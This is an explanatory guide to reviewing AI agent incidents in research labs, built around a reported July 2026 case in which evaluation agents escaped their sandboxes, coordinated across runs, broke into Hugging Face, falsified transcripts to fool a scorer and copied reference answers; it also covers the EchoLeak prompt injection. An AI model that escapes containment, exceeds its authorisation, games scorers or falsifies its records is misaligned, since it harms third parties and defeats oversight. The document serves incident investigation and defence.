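# What to document after an AI agent incident in a research setting

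## Agent incidents in research settings and the purpose of a review

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. Laboratories run agents internally long before customers see them, and sometimes an agent does something there that nobody authorised. It might reach a network outside its test environment, or copy the answer to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. A post-incident review is a written report in which the organisation reconstructs the incident, explains its causes and sets out the changes it will make.

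A review has to distinguish the parts of an agent. A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, also called scaffolding, is the software that builds the model's prompts, runs the commands it outputs and returns the results. The model uses each result to generate its next command, and the cycle continues until the model finishes or exhausts its budget. Most agents also receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the task. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's machine whose changes to the system left the computer unusable. Without that access, the same model could at most have given bad advice. Laboratories therefore usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what they can reach.

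### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

The fullest public record of an agent incident in a research setting concerns OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent tries to turn a given vulnerability into a working exploit. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but some got out through a shared internal package service and inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

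According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the account with a researcher from Redwood Research.

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, when it knew that an autonomous agent system had broken in but not which model powered it. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) named its own models as the source, and Axios covered both companies' statements in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation followed in August.

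### Why research runs differ from products

Research settings include training runs, evaluations and staff use of models, whether at a laboratory, a contractor or an institute. A reviewer has to establish which safeguards were running before asking which one failed, because some may have been turned off deliberately. For the ExploitGym runs, OpenAI switched off its safeguard classifiers, the separate models that detect or block dangerous requests and actions. It wanted to estimate the most its models could do, and a classifier that stopped an agent partway would have hidden that. The agents also ran without the system prompts and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. Without these safeguards, containment depended mostly on the sandbox and the network controls around it.

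The models involved may also be unknown outside the laboratory. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, was on sale in a version with full safeguards. The other, which drove most of the intrusion, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a small number of its staff used. METR's investigators could not query the prototype, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Investigators can rerun the situation with a commercial model to test a guess about why it acted as it did, but when they cannot query the model, they have to rely on what the laboratory recorded at the time.

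The number of copies also matters. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were a small minority. If one agent in fifty does something odd, a researcher with ten runs will probably never see it, but a researcher with tens of thousands of runs will have hundreds of cases. In July, those agents found one another. Nobody can read the records of that many runs. METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent run's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. Its three investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are estimates.

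During training, the laboratory's software scores each attempt and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well, so successful cheating makes later cheating more likely. An incident that seems over when the run ends may therefore still affect how the model behaves.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Which of these events a laboratory has to review depends partly on what it calls an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed a pair of definitions that start from harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set them out. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, or of several, leads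 directly or indirectly to one of four classes of harm:

- injury or harm to the health of people;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event of the same sort that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The OECD's *Name it to tame it* puts harm first because technical standards and regulations already centre on it, and because regulators in different countries need common reference points.

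Some of Perset and Aranda's clarifications are important for laboratories. Harm can arise while a system is still in development, the events can include interactions between agents, and harm to property includes financial and reputational harm to an organisation. On that reading, the July attack was fairly clearly an AI incident, even though OpenAI had not deployed the prototype and no customer had asked for anything.

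A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. Wei and Heim count them as incidents, along with events that caused harm, and use "hazard" for a standing condition of the system. If a laboratory promises to review all its incidents, the amount of work therefore depends heavily on which definition it uses.

OpenAI's technical report describes events that are hard to classify under either definition. On May 8, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on linked files, which it could not fetch because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended to set an impossible task. The agent tried to compromise the package service to get out, but failed and left only a stray file behind. Nobody was harmed, so this was not an AI incident. Whether it was a hazard depends on what the agent would have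 done with a connection, and it would most likely have downloaded the files. Yet by May 26, other agents had reached the internet through the same service. A reviewer who screened for harm could easily have discarded the failed attempt, which was evidence of an unsolvable task, an exposed service and a model that would attack it.

The second example looks milder still. On May 12 an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began to find such notes and write their own. They exploited no vulnerability, since OpenAI had issued them the credentials for installing software, and the notes themselves damaged nothing. OpenAI holds that communication between agents is not inherently a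 problem, and it trains its models to cooperate through an official tool. In July agents used a similar board to share Hugging Face credentials, but in mid-May it would have taken real foresight to call the notes a plausible route to harm. Even so, an observer in May could already see that runs which should have been separate no longer were.

Cheating inside the sandbox is the hardest of these to classify. OpenAI asked an agent in training to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent could send test inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs. It found a flaw in the setup, gained access to the library and copied the reference answer into its submission, which earned it a reward. No outsider lost anything. Any harm from such an event would come through the model's later behavior, perhaps months afterward and in a different task. OpenAI later reviewed the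 models' reasoning and found that such cheating had become more common as training went on, in the same runs that fed into the July attack. Perset and Aranda allow for this because they count elements of a system's design and training among the hazards. But the harm is plausible because of the trend, which no one can see in a single transcript.

So the hazard definition can cover all of these cases, but only for a reader who already suspects what they could lead to. A laboratory that reviewed only AI incidents would have reviewed none of them. Ezell and colleagues likewise define agent incidents by harm, but add that their method of analysis also works for hazards.

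A reasonable objection to reviewing a wider range of incidents is that a full written review of every case of cheating would bury the serious ones. Most of the cheating that OpenAI sees consists of finding answers on public websites or in version history, and sometimes a hidden shortcut is what the developer wants. It is better for staff to ask first whether the agent crossed a boundary that the setting was supposed to have. An agent that looks something up with the internet access it was given has not crossed one, but the agents that attacked the package service, wrote to each other across runs or broke into the reference library did. Staff can log every crossing briefly and keep the full review for crossings that recur, spread between agents or expose a weak control. OpenAI is moving in this direction by developing severity-based triggers for escalation, which include attempts to get around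 boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, whether or not anyone was harmed.

### How a review differs from other accounts

Several documents can follow from one event, and a reader can easily take one for another.

| Document | Who produces it | What it is for | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Monitoring software or a member of staff | To make someone look | Gives a signal without a cause |
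| Public disclosure | The company responsible or the company affected | To warn and inform outsiders quickly | Rests on preliminary findings |
| Regulatory notification | A company with a legal duty to report | To inform an authority | Legal thresholds decide what goes in |
| Incident-database entry | Database staff, volunteers or software | To track patterns across many incidents | Draws mostly on public information |
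| Independent investigation | Outsiders with access to the evidence | To check or add to the laboratory's account | Covers only an agreed scope |
| Post-incident review | The organisation that ran the agent | To explain causes and decide on changes | The author has a stake in the findings |

A review is long because it searches for causes. It looks for contributing factors, which are conditions that made the incident more likely or more severe, even if none was the only cause. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, and no single alarm or log line would have revealed it. The company concluded that several changes to its training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination.

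An alert can be correct but give investigators no lead. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual account activity in its research systems, but nothing at the time suggested a link with Hugging Face. Staff made the connection a day later, after they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service.

Disclosures sacrifice some completeness for speed, which is reasonable as long as readers know it. On July 21 OpenAI called the second model a "pre-release model". A week later it explained that the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. Anyone who read only the first disclosure would have expected OpenAI to release the model soon.

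Legal notification is the least settled of these forms. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, and the EU's applies to "serious incidents". Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that no operational criteria yet exist for deciding when a case needs international coordination. Nothing that happened in May would have met a threshold of serious harm.

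Wei and Heim also explain why a notification is a poor substitute for a review. Reporting systems can aim at learning or at accountability, but few achieve both, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer information. A laboratory's own review faces the same tension. OpenAI presented its technical report as lessons for the industry, but it also had outside counsel on the response, assisted by experts including the security firm CrowdStrike. Involving counsel is normal after a breach, but it means readers should expect careful wording where liability is a concern.

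Databases are the furthest removed from the evidence. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, describe the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which picks up events from news outlets, and the AI Incident Database, which indexes harms and near harms from deployed systems. A note between agents in a training run would appear in neither unless the laboratory published it. Perset and colleagues propose 29 criteria for reporting an incident, but they state that their framework gives no guidelines on preventive or corrective action. As Ezell and colleagues point out, public records also tend to lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, and this material often contains the explanation.

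Outside investigators can see such material, within limits. Under terms agreed with OpenAI, METR did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned remedies were adequate, so those questions remained for OpenAI's own review. Both organisations had access to the agents' reasoning, but their accounts of the agents' motives differ. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks were impossible and wanted a way to fake a pass. METR's account is better supported on this point because it quotes the agents' reasoning at length, though METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing. The difference affects the remedy. Moving the answers out of reach would help if the agents wanted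 answers, but if they wanted to fool the scorer, the impossible tasks and the agents' beliefs about scoring need attention first.

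## The evidence a review rests on

To settle a disagreement like the one between OpenAI and METR over the agents' motives, a reviewer has to know which records can test which explanation, and how far to trust those records. Ezell and colleagues worked out an answer to the first question a year before the attack. The attack is a hard test of how far the records can be trusted.

### Three kinds of cause

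Ezell and colleagues took their approach from aviation, where investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System to sort the causes of an accident into four levels. These are the processes of the whole organisation, the supervision above the pilot, the conditions in which the pilot acted and, last, the unsafe act itself, such as a pilot's slip. A finding of "pilot error" can be true but still explain the accident poorly, because it leaves out what made the error likely.

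The version for agents has three categories. System factors are the features of an agent that stay the same between uses: its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and harness. Contextual factors are specific to a particular run and include the task, the tools and the information the agent comes across. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task, and are the closest of the three to the incident.

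Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors into four stages, which they illustrate with a coding agent that has to add payments to a website. The agent might overlook code that already does part of the job (observation), or not realise that a subscription means billing the customer repeatedly (understanding). It might build its own card form although a safer ready-made one exists (decision-making), or decide well but write the code without error handling (execution). An observer can see all of these flaws in the agent's outputs and behavior, and Ezell and colleagues don't claim that a model thinks as a person does.

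Most incidents have causes in more than one category, which is useful because different people can fix different causes. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The developer can filter what reaches the model, and whoever runs the agent can keep it away from untrustworthy sites. Some factors fit two categories. A reward function is part of the system but also encodes the goal of the task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to file such a factor wherever it best helps them find a fix.

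The agent framework lacks aviation's categories for supervision and the organisation, though. On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. An aviation investigator would probably classify that advice under supervision, but the agent framework has no category for it. A research laboratory should also keep the records that could explain the advice, such as on-call notes and staff messages, which are missing from the framework's list of evidence.

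### Which records test which causes

Ezell and colleagues group the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information. The table below condenses theirs.

| Class | Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompts | Yes | | |
| Activity logs | User prompts and outside information given to the model | | Yes | |
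| Activity logs | Logs of each harness component | Yes | | |
| Activity logs | Reasoning traces, responses, actions and log metadata | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation and access | Documentation, change logs and internal artifacts | Yes | | |
| System documentation and access | Configuration, and access to the model (mainly for reruns) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool information | Identity, version, functions, instructions, access requirements, state and errors | | Yes | |

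Activity logs should cover each component separately, because a reviewer with only the model's record can blame the wrong component. Suppose a coding agent leaves a bug in place after its harness fails to pass on some error messages. This looks like carelessness in the model's outputs, but an investigator can see from the harness log that those messages never reached the model.

Investigators can use change logs to examine system factors, by checking whether a behavior began with a recent update. They can use tool information to examine the context. For example, a limit on how often an agent could call a service might explain why the agent fell back on a worse method.

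Cognitive errors are the hardest to test. Only reasoning traces, recorded actions and their metadata provide direct evidence of them. Configuration and model access help mostly by letting investigators rerun the situation. Investigators of the July attack could not rerun the prototype because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it afterwards.

### What goes in the report and what the laboratory keeps

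Ezell and colleagues divide each class of information into a part that goes into the incident report by default and a part that the developer stores for investigators who ask for it. The division depends mostly on how sensitive the material is.

The report contains redacted excerpts from the activity logs or harmless parts of them, such as tool outputs that reveal nothing about a user. The developer keeps the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, along with timestamps, anonymised identifiers for users and sessions, and identifiers for the model or component that produced each entry.

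The report identifies the system by its exact model and version, links to any public documentation, and lists the run settings that are not sensitive. The developer keeps fuller documentation of training, evaluations and safeguards, and a change log for every version. After a severe incident, investigators may also need supervised access to the harness code or the model itself.

The report identifies each tool and its version, and describes what the agent could do with it and whether the tool required credentials. If the documentation is public, the report should link to an archived copy from the time of the incident, because the live page may have changed. The developer keeps a record of the calls the agent attempted, the results and errors that came back, the instructions the agent had received about the tool, and the tool's state before, during and after the incident. The developer also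 records how the agent gained access. The developer may have issued a credential, a user may have supplied one, or the agent may have created its own account. In July the agents also used credentials that strangers had left exposed on the internet.

Ezell and colleagues were thinking mainly of customer products, where prompts contain private information. An internal evaluation usually involves no customers, so the sensitive material is more likely to be the laboratory's own, such as working exploits, benchmark answers and details of unreleased models. Privacy is therefore a weaker reason to withhold records of a research incident, but security can be a stronger one.

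### What public information left open about EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues tried their framework on EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to see how much an outsider could find out. Security researchers at Aim Labs had found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. They reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

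Public information was enough to name a candidate cause in each category. One system factor was that Copilot's harness neither caught the malicious input nor stopped the confidential output. Its design is not public, so an outsider cannot tell whether it lacked the necessary filter or had one that failed. The contextual factor was the attacker's request in an inbox that Copilot could read, though it is still unclear which wordings would trigger the failure. As for the cognitive error, the model may have either mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

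Those two errors call for different fixes. If the model could not distinguish the user's instructions from others, the developer could mark the user's text more clearly. If it did distinguish them, clearer marking would do little, and the developer would have to change how the model responds to instructions from other sources or restrict the data it can send out. A reasoning trace might show which error occurred. Investigators would also need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and outputs, and documentation of Microsoft's defences and the patch. Without those, nobody outside Microsoft can judge whether the patch removed the cause or only blocked the attack the researchers had shown.

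### The records of the July attack

METR had much of the material that was missing for EchoLeak. Its first main source was the copy OpenAI made of the message board on July 20. The copy held about 20 million files and directories, most of them by-products of other agent activity. About 1.2 million entries followed the agents' convention for marking messages, and METR's investigators reassembled these into roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

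The second source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample is useful for reconstructing an attack but poor for estimating how many agents joined in or stayed out. After METR noted that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. Some of these were already in the first set.

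The wider set of evidence changed the findings because it let the investigators trace almost any message to its author. They learned that a recurring word in the messages, which they had assumed was the name of a project phase, was part of an agent's name.

To check how complete its data were, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But the transcripts had gaps. Some ended early, and agents' containers sometimes restarted, which returned the agent to an earlier state and wiped the latest part of its transcript. METR estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of activity on the board. Laboratories can easily overlook this kind of loss because it can happen without any agent tampering with anything.

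The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates were good enough for charts but less reliable for deciding who acted first. One transcript appeared to contain falsified output from before the board existed, and METR concluded that its own dating or the order of the entries was probably wrong. Recording a timestamp on every tool call would have taken very little effort at the time.

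### Falsified transcripts

About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contain false entries. In at least 96 of them, an agent altered the record of a tool call so that it differed from what happened. In one test, a command should have printed a certain word and then paused, but the transcript shows a different word and no pause. The agents were trying to deceive the benchmark's scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task as intended. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

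All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. It found no agent that had falsified many calls to pursue some further aim. The true share is probably somewhat above 7%, because the AI classifier that searched for these cases missed several, including some by the agent that started the message board. Subtler falsification would also have been harder to find.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This looks like a contradiction, since METR got its transcripts from OpenAI.

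Both statements can be true if OpenAI means that nobody altered the stored logs, because an unaltered log can still contain false information. In July, agents edited and deleted log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, which a different mechanism had recorded. METR found no case up to July 13 in which an agent changed an earlier entry in the real transcript. Some agents did feed false results into it, and the log recorded those results correctly.

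OpenAI's sentence could also mean that its monitors always saw what the agents had really done. That would contradict METR's finding if the monitors read the same transcripts as METR, but it could still be true if they had some other record. Neither report specifies what the monitors read. OpenAI's discussion covers training as well as evaluation, so it may concern a partly different set of attempts. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no grader that read transcripts to see how an agent had obtained its answer.

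The first meaning is safer to rely on. A review should therefore establish separately whether anyone could have changed the stored records and whether the entries were true when the system wrote them.

METR's findings also give reviewers reason to trust part of a transcript that contains false entries. The agents had to prepare before they could falsify tool results, and their transcripts show that preparation. Any output the agents could see was also in the transcript. A reviewer who finds the preparation knows where to start distrusting the tool results and can still use what came before.

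METR's confidence extends only to July 13, the end of the period it examined. Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure between then and July 19, and METR cannot rule out that they changed logs during that week. They could also have changed the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because by July 19 they had administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the messages in any important way, because it never saw a deletion succeed and the agents had little reason to delete anything.

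### When AI agents read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The AI agents that read them for METR were based on GPT-5.6 Sol and often directed other agents. Over six days, the investigators used about $400,000 in free computing credit from OpenAI and received well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Some of the errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most such mistakes.

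Bias in an agent's analysis of an incident is harder to detect than a factual error. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labelled it as routine diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up the case did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

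GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used for its analysis, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but is not confident that it would have caught them. A laboratory could avoid this conflict of interest by using a model that had no part in the incident. If that model belongs to another company, the laboratory would have to show that company confidential transcripts, so it should arrange this in advance. It should also arrange a way to run the model without safeguard classifiers before it needs one. The classifiers interfered with METR's analysis at first, presumably because the transcripts were full of hacking. OpenAI then gave METR a way to run GPT-5.6 Sol without them, which METR calls crucial to its work.

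Counts made this way also depend heavily on the instructions. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other kinds of tampering with the scorer. A review that gives such a figure should state the criteria and how many cases a person checked.

### Reasoning traces as evidence

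Reasoning traces are relevant to all three kinds of cause in the table above, and they are often the best available evidence about the agent's decisions. Ezell and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that OpenAI's models reasoned about cheating before they cheated. In one case, the reasoning plainly included a plan to get through an evaluation by skipping the tests.

A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action, a point for which Ezell and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023). Baker and colleagues found that penalising models in training for reasoning about cheating can make the problem worse, because some models learned to hide that reasoning and went on misbehaving. So a reviewer needs to know how the laboratory treated the reasoning during training before deciding how much weight to give it.

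In the July transcripts, agents went to great lengths to falsify their recorded actions but made no apparent effort to falsify their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR is unsure why, but one possibility it raises is that the models had learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning. METR notes that OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, which may help explain the behavior. OpenAI also found its models "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts at deception.

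The traces are good evidence on the matters the agents wrote about, because the agents wrote openly. One agent noted that the user had authorized only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure, so a reviewer can hardly attribute the behavior to a misunderstanding of the task.

The absence of a consideration from a trace is weaker evidence than its presence. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the hacking and found between three and six real examples. This shows how rarely agents wrote about telling a human, but the idea may also have influenced agents that didn't write about it. METR's finding that none of the agents in those examples alerted anyone is firmer, because it concerns what they did.

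Agents can also have several motives for the same action. METR had an analysis agent classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in the records of other runs. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check the classifications closely. If they are roughly right, most of the agents did want the solutions or records that OpenAI's account pointed to, but the scorer was more often their main motive.

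An agent may write down a plan but not carry it out. Other agents pressed one agent to run an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its own task. It hesitated at length, then wrote that it would go ahead, but METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment. For each important piece of reasoning, a reviewer should find the tool call that followed and, where possible, a record of the call's effect that the agent did not control.

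### Host and network logs

Such records usually come from the infrastructure. Host logs record which programs ran on a machine, and network logs record which connections it made. If a host log shows that a machine ran one command and the transcript shows another, the reviewer has found a false entry without having to trust the transcript. This comparison is the most direct way to check OpenAI's statement about its monitors.

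Infrastructure monitoring also produced OpenAI's early warnings. A security tool raised the June 27 alert after detecting network scanning, and the same kind of monitoring produced the July 19 alert. On July 5, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after heavy agent traffic had knocked out the package service.

The best independent records of an incident may belong to another organization. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 about the stolen credentials it had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Its own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the outside storage account that the agents had used. The two companies had identified the same accounts and machines from separate records that they had not yet compared. METR's transcripts are also consistent with Hugging Face's statement that it cut off the attackers on July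 13.

Independent logs also have limits. Many research runs at OpenAI used the same credential for the package service, so an entry under that credential was not enough to identify an agent. Logs are also independent only if agents cannot reach them. On July 19, agents at OpenAI read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports no tampering with the monitoring.

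OpenAI is adding sensors to its host machines and a common monitoring standard across its research systems. It also plans network controls that a compromised run cannot change. Its plan does not cover where it will store the logs. A laboratory would do well to copy its logs, as the system writes them, to a store that nobody can alter with credentials from the research environment.

### How long to keep the records

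Ezell and colleagues found in May 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period for logs that the developer can extend when an investigation begins. They also recommend a longer default for agents that have riskier tools or handle dangerous material.

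A 30-day limit would have been far too short for the July incident. The first agent left a note for others in the package service on May 12. Under that limit, the laboratory would have deleted the record on June 11, a month before the attack, when few people had reason to think it important. According to OpenAI, agents wrote their first known file to the service on April 20, 90 days before the alert that led the company to discover its part in the attack.

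OpenAI evidently kept much of its training data for longer than that, since it later searched the reasoning in millions of past runs for early signs of the behavior. Without those records, it could not have shown that cheating had risen during training.

Storage cost is a stronger argument for short retention than privacy, the usual one, because these transcripts are long, there are tens of thousands of agents, and privacy matters less for internal runs. A laboratory could keep every transcript for a few months and then delete some of those from uneventful runs. For training runs, it makes sense to keep at least the flagged transcripts and a random sample for as long as the model, or any model derived from it, remains in use, because behavior learned in those runs could surface at any point during that time.

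### Stopping the agents without losing the evidence

Responders have to stop an attack quickly, and some of the fastest ways destroy evidence. In early July OpenAI took the compromised package service offline, preserved its storage and brought up a rebuilt version the next day. METR reports that OpenAI assured it the switch erased all the messages on the old board. The two accounts are compatible if the new service started empty and the old storage survived elsewhere. Some record clearly survived, because OpenAI can date the first message on the old service to the minute. But METR saw only one transcript from before the switch, and for June 26 to July 6 it had to rely on OpenAI's word that METR was missing no critical steps.

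Agents had put files in a public account on an outside storage service. In its response later in July, OpenAI set up a controlled process to preserve those files before removing them. This was the right order because responders might otherwise have lost the credentials that linked the agents to Hugging Face.

Other steps are harder to assess. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised, which destroys the data on their disks, and its report does not mention copying the disks first. The report's timeline also lists a clean-up on July 19 at 17:11 UTC, when someone deleted computing resources that agents had created. This was 26 minutes before responders began to stop the runs, and the entry does not identify who did it. A review would have to establish this, because the deletion was containment if responders did it, but if the agents did, they were removing traces of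 their own activity.

The system should also log who or what ended each run, and why. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. If so, the agents never had the chance to submit their answers, and nobody can tell how they would have tried to cheat. With such a log, the investigators would not have had to guess why the agents stopped.

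OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations across the company, and it expects staff to pause suspicious activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The plan does not include saving the state of a run before ending it. Where the technology allows, responders could first cut the network connection, then freeze the run and copy its memory and disk before shutting it down. If thousands of agents are involved, responders may have time to copy only a few. They should start with the agents that coordinated others, since many transcripts will refer back to them.

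The model is evidence too. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed the copies that researchers could access. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it prevented reruns. OpenAI kept the model, so it could still allow reruns later in an environment secure enough to contain it.

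## System architecture and what the agent could reach

A review needs the system topology, which is the map of components in the agent's environment and the connections between them. For example, a network log can prove that an agent's container contacted a package server, but a reviewer can conclude little from that without knowing what the server was connected to.

The table lists what the map should cover, with examples from OpenAI's environment in mid-2026.

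| Component | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Models and subagents | Which model powered each agent, and which agents could start or message others | Some OpenAI runs let an agent delegate work to subagents, but the ExploitGym agents should have worked alone |
| Harness | Where it ran, and which parts an agent could alter | Agents that got out of their containers replaced part of the software that ran their tool calls |
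| Containers and hosts | Which containers shared a machine | Each run had its own container, inside a virtual machine |
| Shared services | Every service that more than one run could use, counting each copy separately | At least two copies of the package service, and a web cache for some runs |
| Network gateways | What they blocked, and who could change them | Outbound controls refused an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet |
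| Targets and scorer | Where they ran and what they received | The programs under attack ran in separate containers |
| Monitoring points | Which connections and runs they covered | The monitors that read agents' reasoning did not cover these evaluations |
| Outside services | Which ones the agents reached, and by what route | Hugging Face, the cloud company Modal and a storage service |

The map should also name the operator of each component, since that is who has to fix it. The package service was Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself. OpenAI could change the network around it, but JFrog had to patch the code. On Modal's platform, a customer was running a security benchmark in an application that required no login. Agents took over the application and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its own platform and isolation had not been breached.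 A map with a single box marked "Modal" would have led readers to blame the platform for a weakness in a customer's application.

### Intended design, deployed configuration and paths used

A reviewer needs three maps of the system's connections: those the engineers intended, those that existed when the run began, and those that carried the agents' traffic during the incident, as far as the logs can show. By comparing the maps, the reviewer can tell whether the laboratory has to correct a setting, repair a component or reconsider the design.

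Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a third party's evaluation environment, or while interacting with one, and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the tests should have run in isolated, fictional environments and that Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,006 runs. It could not have found them in the design documents, which showed no route to the internet.

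The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cyber evaluation of 122 runs. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. A reviewer who looked for an escape or a misconfigured firewall would not have found the cause, because the agents used a connection that AISI had given them. AISI had to reconsider allowing such wide access, and it is now building fine-grained network controls for these tests.

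In OpenAI's July incident, the paths the agents used differed from the deployed configuration. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and intended its agents to have access to the package service, but flaws in the service let agents use it in ways the engineers had not planned.

An agent can also use connections that did not exist when the run began. Agents connected the compromised application at Modal to Hugging Face's private network. On July 19 they created load balancers (which distribute incoming traffic) that may have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to the internet. Configuration files saved at launch would not include these connections.

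### Reachability as paths in a graph

A directed graph is a convenient way to work out what an agent could reach. Each component is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that information can pass in that direction, whether as a request, an upload or a reply. A node is reachable if a chain of arrows leads to it from the agent. To find every reachable node, a reviewer marks the nodes one arrow away from the agent, then the nodes one arrow away from those, and continues until no new ones appear.

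An example environment has five nodes: two agents' containers (A and B), a package service (P), a scorer (S) and the internet (I). Both containers exchange data with P and send their answers to S. P exchanges data with I to download packages. There are no other connections. The table gives the fewest arrows needed to get from each node to each other node.

| From | To A | To B | To P | To S | To I |
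|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| P | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 1 |
| S | no path | no path | no path | – | no path |
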